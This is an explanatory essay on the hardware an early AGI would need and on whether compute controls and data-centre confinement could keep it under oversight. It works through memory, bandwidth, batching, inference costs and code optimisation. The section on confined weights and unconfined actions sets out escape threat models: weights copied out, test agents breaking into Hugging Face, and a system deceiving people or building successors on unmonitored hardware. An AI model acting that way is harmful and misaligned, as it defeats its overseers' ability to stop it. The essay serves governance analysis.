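# Would the first AGI be confined to large data centres? Hardware needs, self-optimisation and compute controls

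## What it takes to run a trained AI model

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a skilled person can do. The most capable AI systems of the mid-2020s are large language models, which read and write text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Such a model's abilities depend mostly on its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in a long computation called training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Most of that hardware is in data centres, buildings that supply power and cooling to thousands of specialised chips.

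Some people expect the first AGI to need so much hardware that only a few large data centres could run it. A government or company would then know where it was and could monitor it and switch it off. Others reply that a system with the skills of a good programmer could rewrite its own software, or train a smaller successor, until the same ability ran on far less hardware. In their view, this self-optimisation could end the confinement to large data centres.

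Much of the case for overseeing AI through its hardware depends on how much hardware a dangerous system needs. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to govern. Large-scale training and use take thousands of chips, which makes the activity detectable, and an owner can deny someone a physical chip, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. The paper also lists progress in algorithms among the limits of this approach. Rules that apply only above some amount of computation (compute thresholds) have the same weakness. If the minimum hardware needed to run a dangerous system at a useful speed shrinks from a building to a cupboard, most of what inspectors now look for will disappear.

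The hardware an AGI would need depends on whether the goal is to train it, to run a single copy, or to run enough copies, fast enough, to have a significant effect on the world. These requirements can differ by factors of thousands. An AGI that needed a hundred thousand chips to train might run on eight, and one copy on eight chips might be no more dangerous than one clever person with an internet connection.

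### Training and inference

Training runs a model on trillions of tokens of text and adjusts its weights slightly after each batch. This takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. Engineers call one such operation a FLOP and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Using this rule, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) estimates that training Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2024, took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

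Inference, the running of a trained model, needs only two operations per parameter for each token it predicts. Most published estimates use Nvidia's H100 chip as a yardstick. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) lists the H100 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, with 80 GB of memory. One H100 at that peak rate would take 200 years to train Llama 3 70B, but if the weights are stored at one byte each, the same chip can hold the whole model and generate up to 47 tokens a second.

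A chip can run a model that it could never have trained, so the hardware used for training is, by itself, weak evidence of where a finished model can run. Although each use costs little, Erdil notes that the combined cost of running a popular model for all its users has come to equal or exceed the cost of training it.

### How a model writes a token

Software first copies the model's weights from disk into the memory attached to the chips, where they stay for as long as the model is in service. When a prompt arrives, the software splits it into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model is a stack of layers, 80 of them in Llama 3 70B. In each layer, the chip multiplies the lists by that layer's weights and passes the result to the next layer. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text,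 and repeats the process for the following token.

Patel and Singh divide the work into two phases with different bottlenecks. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel, so it uses each weight it reads from memory for many tokens, and arithmetic speed is the bottleneck. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time because each token depends on the last. The chip must read the weights from memory again for every new token and uses each weight only once, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. The bottleneck in this phase is memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory each second.

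Weights are not all that the chip has to read. In each layer the model compares the newest token with every earlier one, and to avoid recomputing the earlier tokens the software keeps two lists of numbers for each of them, a "key" and a "value". This working memory, the key-value cache, grows with every token of context. Its size in bytes, at 16-bit precision, is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

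where a "head" is one of the parallel comparison units in a layer. For Llama 3 70B this comes to about a third of a megabyte per token: 1.3 GB for a context of 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for 128,000, in Patel and Singh's table, against 140 GB for the weights at 16 bits. Older designs were far hungrier. *PackKV* (2025) gives the case of a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama model whose cache takes 50 GB at 100,000 tokens, when its weights take only 14 GB. Designers have since let several heads share one set of keys and values, or compressed the lot into a shorter list, and the compression alone cuts the cache about tenfold compared with the original design.

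A long-running agent that keeps a whole project in its context needs much more memory than the model's weights alone require. Anyone estimating the minimum hardware for an AGI therefore has to state how much context its work would need.

### Three formulas and a worked case

Three formulas give a first estimate for any language model.

- Memory for the weights = parameters × bytes per parameter.
- Computation per token ≈ 2 × active parameters, in FLOP (one multiplication and one addition for each).
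- Tokens per second for a single stream of text ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

"Active" parameters matter because most large models are now mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many sub-networks, the experts, and sends each token through only a few. Mistral Large 4, from the French developer Mistral, is a useful example because it is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights, which have been available since 29 October 2026. Mistral (2026) reports that it has 1.05 trillion parameters in total, of which 52 billion are active. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, which reports the model's documentation, it has 128 experts and uses four of them for each token, plus one that all tokens share.

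The weights fill 2.1 TB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. Operators can store them in fewer bits at some loss of accuracy (quantisation), and at 4 bits they fill 525 GB. Producing each token takes about 104 billion FLOP, and at 4 bits the chips must read 26 GB of weights to do it. These per-token figures assume 52 billion active parameters, the top of the range reported at the time of the preview. At the bottom of the range, 49 billion, they fall to 98 billion FLOP and 24.5 GB.

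Suppose a server with eight H100s runs the 4-bit model for one user. Together the chips read 26 TB from memory per second, so fetching 26 GB takes a millisecond. The multiplication takes about 1/75 as long. Faster memory or smaller weights would therefore speed up the model a lot for this user, but faster arithmetic would not help.

The memory formula is fairly accurate in practice, though it gives slightly low estimates. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that the actual 4-bit file is about 610 GB, or 4.6 bits per parameter. This is roughly as expected, since 4-bit formats also store scaling factors for small groups of weights and usually leave some layers at higher precision. The formula also fits the hardware advice for the previous model, Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters. At 8 bits, its weights take 675 GB, just over the 640 GB of an eight-H100 server. NVIDIA's *mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*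 recommends newer chips with more memory for the 8-bit version and H100s only for the 4-bit one.

The speed formula is much looser. It gives an upper limit, and real systems stay well below it once a model is spread over several chips. The formula gives 1,130 tokens a second for the 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B on 24 H100s. The maximum in Erdil's fuller model is 189, even with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. Most of the gap comes from communication between chips. Chips that share a layer must combine their partial results after every matrix multiplication, about four times per layer, and each exchange takes at least 7 microseconds to start. Over 80 layers, that adds more than 2 milliseconds per token, not counting the time to read the weights.

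Adding chips to one copy of a model speeds it up at first, because each chip has fewer weights to read, but the chips take longer to exchange data as more of them take part. Past some number, adding chips slows the copy down. For models like those of 2024 running on H100s, Erdil finds that the best number is mostly in the tens. A data centre with 100,000 chips can therefore run more copies of such a model, but it cannot make one copy think thousands of times faster.

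Parameter counts are also a poor guide to ability. The Tom's Hardware article *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* compares the preview of Large 4 with GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model with 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active. The smaller model scored 42 on a general index of ability and Large 4 scored 38. By the formulas, GLM-5.3-Flash needs 160 GB at 4 bits and reads 9 GB per token, both about a third of the figures for Large 4. Nobody outside the companies can do these calculations for the strongest closed models, because the developers do not publish the models' sizes.

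### Why a data centre is cheaper per token

If the chips have to read the weights for every token anyway, they may as well use them for more than one person. Operators group requests from many users into a batch and advance all of them by one token at each pass. The reading takes as long as before, while the arithmetic grows with the number of users, and since the arithmetic units were idle the extra tokens cost almost nothing. The gain stops when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Erdil derives the batch size at which this happens:

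bytes per parameter × FLOP per second ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

An H100 running a model with 16-bit weights can serve about 300 users at once without slowing any of them down. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 16 GB of weights and fits on a single H100, which Erdil assumes rents for two dollars an hour. One user gets at most about 200 tokens a second, at a cost of $2.70 per million tokens. With 300 users at the same speed, the cost falls below one cent per million. Nobody sells tokens that cheaply. The best commercial offer that Erdil cites for this model was 20 cents per million, though at twice the speed. Still, serving many users on the same chip does lower the cost per token, which explains most of the economic advantage of large, busy installations.

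A mixture-of-experts model needs bigger batches to get the same benefit. Each token passes through only four of Large 4's 128 selectable experts, but different users' tokens go to different experts, so as the batch grows the chips soon have to read nearly all of them. Erdil gives a formula for the expected share of expert weights read, assuming for simplicity that tokens spread evenly and at random. For Large 4, this share is 64% with 32 users and 96% with 100. A pass for 100 users therefore reads about 500 GB, compared with 26 GB for one user. That is 5 GB per token, about a fifth of what a single user's token requires, whereas batching 100 users on a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) would cut the data read per token to a hundredth.

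The key-value cache also limits the gains from batching, because users share the model's weights but each needs a separate cache. *LIMINAL* (2025) calculates that Llama 405B needs 1.4 TB of memory to serve 32 users with contexts of 128,000 tokens each. *HiKV* (2026) shows that in the much smaller Llama 3 8B, with long contexts, the cache accounts for around 20% of the data the chip reads when serving one user and over 90% when serving 64. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) finds that as contexts lengthen, the useful arithmetic per byte read falls towards a minimum that does not depend on the batch size. For a common design that minimum is 8 FLOP per byte, while an H100 needs about 300 to keep its arithmetic units busy. The paper concludes that decoding is memory-bound in every case that matters. Erdil's analysis allows for an exception, since models with the compressed cache introduced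 by the Chinese company DeepSeek do more arithmetic on fewer bytes and can hit the arithmetic limit first at long contexts. In either case, batching helps most with short conversations and less with agents that work for hours on one long task.

Someone who runs a model alone may pay about twenty times as much per token as a provider's customer. At Erdil's price, an eight-H100 server costs $16 an hour. If it wrote 100 tokens a second for a single user of Large 4, a million tokens would cost about $44, while Mistral charges $2.10. The speed is a guess, but a reasonable one given Erdil's results for similar models. This price difference is enough to drive nearly all ordinary customers to a data centre, but it would hardly stop a determined group or an AI system with a reason to run elsewhere.

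### One card, one server, one cluster

A chip here means a processor together with its own fast memory. A server, or node, typically joins eight of them in one chassis. A cluster is any set of servers that works as a single system, and a data centre is the building that usually holds it. The chips sit close together because data transfer is roughly eight times slower at each step outward. An H100 reads its own memory at 3,300 GB a second, but it receives data from other chips in the same server at 450 GB a second and from chips in other servers at 50 GB a second.

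The table applies the formulas to the 610 GB version of Large 4. The gaming card is Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, which came out in 2025. The B200, from the generation after the H100, has about 180 GB of memory and 8 TB a second of bandwidth. The speeds are theoretical maximums for one user.

| Hardware | Memory | Bandwidth | Does Large 4 fit? | Ceiling, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | No: the weights alone would fill 20 cards | n/a |
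| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | 26 TB/s | Barely, with 30 GB left for the cache | 1,000 |
| Server with eight B200s | 1.44 TB | 64 TB/s | Yes, with 830 GB left | 2,500 |

The gaming card's memory is fast enough to run Large 4 but too small to hold it. If the weights fitted, 1.8 TB a second would allow nearly 70 tokens a second, faster than anyone reads. The card can hold a model of about 50 billion parameters at 4 bits, with a little room for context. An owner can also keep most of a larger model on a disk or in the computer's ordinary memory, but the slower storage then limits the speed. At 10 GB a second, Large 4 would need more than two seconds for each token.

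According to Lautier, Mistral's minimum for the 4-bit version is four B200s or four of the newer B300s, and all the examples in the model's documentation use eight chips. Either way, that is one machine, which a university department or a mid-sized company could own. To train the model, Mistral used 3,800 chips from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell line, which includes the B200. That is a small cluster by the standards of the largest companies. The biggest cluster that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* recorded in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and drew around 300 megawatts. The performance of the leading machines was then doubling every nine months, so the largest today are probably several times more powerful.

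Training a model like Large 4 took thousands of chips, but running a single copy takes four to eight. Running many copies again requires a cluster, though it is less clear what counts as a copy, because a server holding one set of weights can generate a hundred separate streams of text at once, each for a different task. If Mistral's 3,800 chips had the memory and bandwidth of B200s and served Large 4 in groups of eight, the resulting 475 servers could run 47,500 streams. Each stream would have about 8 GB for its cache, enough for 25,000 tokens at Llama 3 70B's rate, and could generate at most about 45 tokens a second with the caches full. Someone who downloaded the weights could run a hundred of these streams on one such server.

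## The case that early general AI would need a data centre

Mistral's Large 4 runs on a single server. People who expect the first AGI to stay inside a few large data centres therefore have to explain why it would be so much harder to run than a strong open model of 2026. Their best argument has three premises:

1. The first system to reach a new ability is usually the largest and least optimised one.
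2. It may reach that ability by spending a great deal of inference on each task.
3. Its effect on the world depends on having many copies, all running fast.

Together these points imply that an AGI would at first need thousands of chips to have large effects, and few organisations own that many. The argument does not depend on this limit being permanent. Even a year or two of confinement to data centres would give a government time to study the system and decide what to do about it.

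### New abilities arrive in expensive models

A developer who wants to be first to reach some ability has little reason to make the model cheaper to run before it works. It is quicker to buy more chips, train a bigger model and let it reason for longer, then cut running costs once there are customers to serve. Some of those savings can't come earlier anyway, because distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a large one, requires the large model to exist first.

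Price records fit this pattern. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the price of getting a fixed score from a language model fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplies the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price on offer at the time, then tracks the price of a given score among the models that gave the best value. The estimated yearly fall is a factor of 5.3 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5), and 11.7 on a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, the estimate is 4.7, but the interval is wide enough to include no fall.

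Costs fell fastest for the best models, by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of science scores and 1.7 in the lowest. Being first to reach a high score therefore costs many times more than reaching the same score a year later.

A record may also come from a model that is no bigger than its predecessor but produces far more tokens per question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), cites reports from late 2024 that the leading companies had gained little from training models much bigger than GPT-4. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, improved instead by writing out long chains of reasoning before it answered, and its scores rose as it wrote more.

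This difference matters for confinement. A bigger model needs more memory as soon as it starts, whereas a model that reasons for longer needs more chip-hours, which its owner can supply by using many chips or by running fewer chips for longer.

### Paying for longer reasoning

Ord's paper asks what happens if companies put most of their extra computing power into inference while people use a model, and much less into training. Earlier studies suggested that ten times more inference improves performance about as much as three to ten times more training. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb, with every gain counted in powers of ten:

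equivalent gain in training = actual gain in training + 0.7 × gain in inference

By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference performs like one trained with nearly 10²⁷. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training, so this model would fall below the threshold despite performing like one well above it. Ord adds that many ways of spending inference stop helping after a point. But the companies were quickly raising that limit. OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model.

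Several consequences Ord draws support confinement. When a company finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run copies of it. If every task takes 100 times more inference, those chips can handle only 1% as many tasks on launch day. The first human-level systems might even cost more than the people whose work they could do. Researchers could then study the systems, and show them to political leaders, before the systems had transformed anything. Stealing a model would also be less worthwhile, since a thief who wanted to use it on a commercial scale would still have to pay for inference, which would cost more than the training the theft had avoided. The cost of inference would also make open-weight models less useful to those who download them, and less dangerous.

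But Ord also expects heavy inference to reduce the need for single enormous data centres. Companies can spread inference over many sites, whereas training benefits greatly from having all its chips in one place. That would make it harder for a government to track the leading models by watching only the largest data centres. On this account, early AGI would need a lot of hardware, but not necessarily in one well-known building.

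Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best available model on their tests grew between 3 and 18 times a year, over the same period in which reaching a fixed score became 5 to 10 times cheaper. Both trends are possible together because, if the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score needs a hundred times more inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did. In an extreme case from their paper, OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task in its most expensive setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

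A more recent project also spent heavily, but on many attempts that each occupied little hardware. In September 2026, Epoch AI ran AI models on problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as part of its FrontierMath project. It spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours for each problem. Spending $300 over 72 hours comes to about $4 an hour, which would rent two H100s at the price Erdil assumes. Those two would be part of a bigger installation that served other users at the same time.

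### Many copies, running fast

A single copy of an AGI might achieve no more than one capable person, so predictions of sudden, enormous effects assume many copies. *Counting AGIs* quotes the best-known version, in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says the hardware that trained a model could run millions of copies of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

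*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives the most detailed calculation. It accompanies AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds increasingly capable systems named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. Dean expects the leading AI company in early 2027 to use 6% of its computing power to run about 300,000 copies of its AI, which would do AI research at around twenty times the speed of human thought.

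Running each agent faster means running fewer agents on the same chips. Dean considers a model with 10 trillion parameters running on 1,000 large inference chips of a kind he expects companies to design by 2027. Together, the chips match 100,000 H100s in arithmetic and 200,000 in memory bandwidth. If every chip holds its own copy of the weights and 440 agents share each copy, the installation runs 440,000 agents at 45 tokens a second each. If ten chips share each copy and only ten agents use it, the installation runs 1,000 agents at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each agent is thirty times faster, but total output drops to about a fifteenth.

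Smaller fleets already exist. Anthropic has reported roughly 30,000 agents on one internal platform. If all of them ran at once on a model as light as Large 4, with each server handling a hundred streams, they would fill 300 servers, or 2,400 chips. A heavier model would need more. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that the company's inference hardware could support millions of digital workers, but cautions that present systems cannot do all the tasks a human worker does.

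The hardware for such fleets is improving faster than the usual measures suggest. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while peak arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. The index gives memory a large role because it assumes that each agent keeps 262,000 tokens of context in the cache. By this index, one GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, equals eight H200s, the H100's successor with more memory. This may overstate the GB300's advantage, since the chip reached only about half the predicted throughput when Epoch AI checked the estimate with a real model, Kimi K3. Still, a fleet of a given size needs fewer chips with each generation, even without improvements to the model.

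Demand may grow even faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a shortage, worst for agents with long contexts, that would raise the price of the best models and push ordinary users towards smaller ones. A shortage would help confine early AGI to large data centres for a while, because only the owners of the largest fleets of chips could run the newest systems in bulk.

This part of the case is strong for economic upheaval and automated research, which both take a large workforce. It is weaker for other dangers, such as a break-in to a company's network, which might take only one capable agent. An agent that made money from the break-in could then rent more hardware.

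### How long the expense lasts

In a later essay, Ord argued that inference would remain expensive because reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, mostly teaches them to make good use of longer outputs. The company has to pay to generate those longer outputs every time the model is used. From charts that OpenAI published with o1, he estimated that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computation to match the improvement from 100 times more inference.

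Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that hard new tasks cost a lot at first, but disputes the estimate of that cost and how long it lasts. The charts contain few points, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the computation axis. More importantly, the cost of reaching a given ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of difficult mathematics. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall 5 to 10 times a year. At the faster rate, a task that cost $50,000 when an AI could first do it would cost $500 two years later.

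Epoch AI has doubts about its own trend, because there may be a minimum size for a competent general agent, heavily distilled models seem brittle, and benchmarks probably overstate their abilities. Price is also an imperfect guide to hardware needs, because competition between sellers can lower prices without reducing the number of chips needed. Gundlach and colleagues try to separate the causes by looking only at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because anyone can host them, and removing the effect of cheaper chips. The remaining fall in price is a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

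A threefold yearly efficiency gain is a better guide than a tenfold one to how long the first AGI would be confined to data centres. If it needed a thousand chips, the same work would need the equivalent of one chip after three years at the tenfold rate, or a little over six years at the threefold rate. Even the threefold rate may overstate how quickly the minimum hardware shrinks, because some of the gain comes from models that reason more briefly, which finishes the job sooner but doesn't make the weights smaller.

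Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, questions Ord's interpretation of the rising bills. Its essay *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models now complete much bigger tasks, which would use more computation even if nothing else had changed. In another essay, Redwood Research estimates that on tasks of the length at which frontier models succeed half the time, the models cost roughly 3% as much as a person, and that this share has not risen as the models improved. If that holds for AGI, the first human-level systems would be cheap compared with human staff, and there might be no period in which they are too expensive to deploy.

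Companies can also use inference during training, which could make confinement to data centres more or less likely. A model reasons at length, a new model learns to give the same answers without the reasoning, and the company repeats the process. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, which trained its network on the results of its own searches through possible moves. With search, the finished program had a rating of 5,185, while the best human players are in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network alone reached 3,055, about the level of a professional, using almost no inference compute. It still needed search to play far above human level. Nobody knows whether language models can improve in the same way. If they can, human-level ability might not require large amounts of inference compute for long, though ability well above that level might.

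### One copy of Agent-2

The argument so far concerns fleets and frontier budgets, but running a single copy takes far less hardware than training did, as with Large 4. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) writes that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Barnett allows that dangerous amounts of inference might take large clusters, but that concerns how much work the model does rather than the hardware needed to run one copy.

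A reader of AI 2027 objected that only a few servers could host a system as expensive as Agent-2. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, agreed that it could not run on personal computers but thought many servers were big enough, including some in universities and hobby projects. As he remembered the scenario, OpenBrain owned about 15% of the world's AI computing power and could run about a million copies with all of it, so one copy would need roughly a ten-millionth of the world's AI chips.

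His division gives 1.5 ten-millionths, which he rounds down. Converting this fraction into a number of chips requires the world total, usually expressed in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Dean forecasts 38 million of these for the period when OpenBrain trains Agent-2. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the measured total for January 2026 at just over 15 million.

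All these figures are averages over agents that run in batches and share one copy of the model's weights, so they don't apply to an agent that runs alone, which needs a full copy. A model with 10 trillion parameters, Dean's estimate for early 2027, takes up 5 TB at 4 bits per parameter.

| Way of counting | H100s per copy |
|---|---|
| Dean's plan for early 2027: 400,000 H100-equivalents for 300,000 copies | 1.3 |
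| One ten-millionth of 15 million | 1.5 |
| One ten-millionth of 38 million | 3.8 |
| 15% of 38 million, divided among a million copies | 5.7 |
| Enough memory for one full set of weights | 63 |

A single copy thus needs eleven times the hardware that Kokotajlo's inputs imply, and over forty times the figure for January 2026. In practice it needs eight servers with 64 chips in total, which would rent for $128 an hour at Erdil's price. The bandwidth formula limits them to at most 42 tokens a second, about three times the ten words a second that Dean counts as human thinking speed, and a real system would be slower. The weights would leave 120 GB of memory free, enough for the caches of four agents at Dean's 25 GB each. The first copy is by far the most expensive, and anyone who can afford it is close to affording a small workforce, because doubling the hardware to 128 chips would leave room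 for about 200 agents.

Kokotajlo's conclusion still holds after the correction. Dean expects owners outside the largest technology companies to hold 14% of the world's AI hardware by the end of 2027. The same share of 38 million H100-equivalents would be 5.3 million, or about 83,000 groups of 64. This overstates the number of usable sites, because many of the chips will not be in well-connected groups of that size, but it is far more than a few data centres. The estimate could also be wrong about the model's size. If the 10 trillion parameters were only the active ones, and the whole model were twenty times larger, as Large 4 is, its weights would fill 100 TB and need 1,250 H100s. Even then, owners outside the largest companies would have enough hardware for more than 4,000 copies.

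Longer reasoning doesn't require more than the 64 chips either. At 42 tokens a second, one copy would take 33 hours to write the 5 million tokens that GPT-5.2 used on FrontierMath, and 12 days to write o4-mini's 43 million. A user would need more hardware only to get the answer sooner.

The average share of hardware per agent is still the right measure for fleets, and it may be falling. A study by Jason Li, listed on Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models. Each frontier agent's share would be between a third and a seventeenth of Kokotajlo's ten-millionth.

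### Confined weights, unconfined actions

If the first AGI needs a large data centre to be of much use, it would be easier to control than a program that anyone could run. Its owner, or a government with authority over the owner, could stop it by cutting the power to a known building. A thief with the weights could not run the system at full strength without a similar building, and a rival would need months or years to construct one.

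The switch stops the running copies but does not delete the stored ones. Five terabytes of weights fit on one large hard disk, and an ordinary gigabit connection can copy them in about eleven hours. A stolen copy that is too big to run today may be practical to run in a few years, when chips have more memory and software needs less of it. Unless someone also guards the files, the need for large hardware therefore protects the weights only while that need lasts.

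A system can also act far away while its weights stay where they are. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An AI agent produces text, which ordinary software turns into commands, emails and requests to websites. At 42 tokens a second, the text comes to less than 200 bytes a second, which even a very slow internet connection can carry.

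Cutting the power would end such an attack but not undo it. Programs the system had installed on other machines would keep running, people it had hired or deceived would still have their instructions, and any smaller successor it had designed might run on unmonitored hardware. An operator can prevent much of this by keeping the system off the internet, but then the system could not do most of the work that customers would pay for.

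The value of a switch also depends on how soon someone uses it. In Dean's forecast for early 2027, 300,000 copies think at about twenty times human speed. For each day the operator took to notice a problem, the copies would do as much thinking as six million people do in a day.

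## How software changes cut the hardware a model needs

One copy of a 10-trillion-parameter model takes 64 H100s, almost entirely because the weights have to fit in memory. People who expect an AI system to run on less hardware by "optimising its own code" may mean any of four changes. The system could write faster programs that compute the same result. It could store its weights less precisely, or drop some of them. It could keep most of the weights on a disk and fetch them when a token needs them, or it could train a smaller model to replace itself. Only the faster programs are code optimisation in the ordinary sense, and they reduce the minimum hardware the least.

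### Faster programs, same output

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip, such as a matrix multiplication. Engineers speed it up by changing the order of the work and where the chip stores intermediate results. They do this without changing the model's weights, and the output stays the same apart from rounding.

Changing the order of the calculations can greatly reduce the memory needed for attention, the step that compares tokens with one another. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, one head in one layer produces a table of up to 10 billion scores, or 20 GB at 16 bits per score. Older software wrote this table to the chip's main memory and then read it back. The FlashAttention kernels compute the table in tiles small enough to stay inside the processor, so they never store the full table.

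Engineers have to redo much of this work for each generation of chips. Nvidia's B200 multiplies matrices more than twice as fast as the H100 but is no faster at computing exponentials, which attention uses to turn scores into proportions. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) calculate that for a typical tile the exponentials take 2,048 clock cycles, the same as the multiplications. Their kernel does both at once and moves some exponentials to other units, which approximate them with polynomials. It reaches 71% of the B200's peak arithmetic speed and runs up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's own library.

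The share of peak speed that a program already reaches is its utilisation, and it sets a ceiling on any further gain:

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ utilisation

Better kernels can make a program that runs at 40% of the chip's peak at most 2.5 times as fast, and one that runs at 71% at most 1.4 times as fast. The best attention kernels are now even closer to the limit. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) estimates that its kernel would run only about 3.7% faster if the matrix units were never idle.

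Training runs often leave more of the chips' capacity unused. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21% for a run on Nvidia's B300 chips, so better software could speed up the run by at most 4.8 times on the same hardware. The utilisation figure counts only the arithmetic that the model requires, so it falls when chips wait for data or for one another. Slow restarts after interruptions lowered the average to 18%, and faster kernels could not recover that time.

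A faster kernel also speeds up only its own part of the work. If attention takes 30% of the running time and a new kernel makes it 1.3 times faster, the whole program gains about 7%. The same limit applies to faster chips. The B300 does 4-bit multiplications 1.5 times as fast as the GB200, but *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) found no such gain for attention as a whole, because the steps around the multiplications became the bottleneck. In one test on long sequences, the older GB200 was slightly faster.

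For inference, utilisation has to be measured on the busiest part of the chip. When an eight-H100 server runs Large 4 for one user, that part is the memory. The arithmetic units work for about a seventy-fifth of the time that the chips spend reading weights, but this idle time doesn't allow a 75-fold gain, because the memory limits the speed. A kernel that already reads at 80% of the memory's top speed can gain at most another 25%.

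Scheduling software can use some of that idle arithmetic capacity by processing several users' requests together. vLLM, a widely used inference program, adds a new request to the batch as soon as another finishes, and splits long prompts into pieces so that they don't delay other requests. These methods raise the output of a busy server but do little for someone who runs a single stream of text.

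Speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens for the large one to check, does help a single stream. Checking several tokens takes little longer than producing one, because the chip reads the weights only once. The software keeps the draft tokens up to the first one that fails the check, plus one token from the large model. The rule for accepting tokens preserves the large model's probabilities, so in theory the output is no worse. If the draft model proposes *k* tokens, each with an independent chance *a* of acceptance, and one draft pass takes a fraction *c* of the time of a large pass, then

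speed-up ≈ (1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) ÷ [(1 − *a*) × (1 + *k* × *c*)]

*Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured these quantities in vLLM with three draft tokens at a time. On school mathematics problems, a 70-billion-parameter model accepted 75% of the draft tokens, and each draft pass took about 12.5% as long as a pass of the large model. The formula gives a speed-up of 2.0. A model that is already small has less to gain from this technique. An 8-billion-parameter model accepted 81% of the draft tokens, but each draft pass took an estimated 37.5% as long as a pass of the model itself, so the formula gives a speed-up of only 1.4.

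The speed-ups that Liu and colleagues measured were mostly in this range, and they fell as batches grew. One method sped up an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 1.73 times for a single user but only 1.21 times with 128. *Scaling LLM Speculative Decoding* (2025) explains that the method can gain only from arithmetic capacity that the chip would otherwise leave idle, and a large batch leaves little. *AgentSpec* (2026) found a sharper decline in a test with coding agents, from a speed-up of over 2.5 times for a single stream to a net slowdown when the maximum batch size exceeded 32. Developers can gain more speed by adding hardware. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports almost five times the speed of ordinary decoding when drafting runs on its own chips.

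On home computers the results are less reliable. *Lossless but Not Free* (Chordiya, 2026) reports a speed-up of at best 1.61 times in tests on Apple machines, and three of the five configurations ran slower with a draft model than without one. In some cases the draft model was not much faster than the main model, and in others the software checked the draft tokens one at a time instead of together.

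None of these methods makes the weights smaller, and speculative decoding requires holding a second model in memory. At best, better kernels could let a company replace 1,000 chips running at 40% utilisation with 400. But a machine with 500 GB of memory still can't load the 610 GB version of Large 4.

### Storing weights in fewer bits

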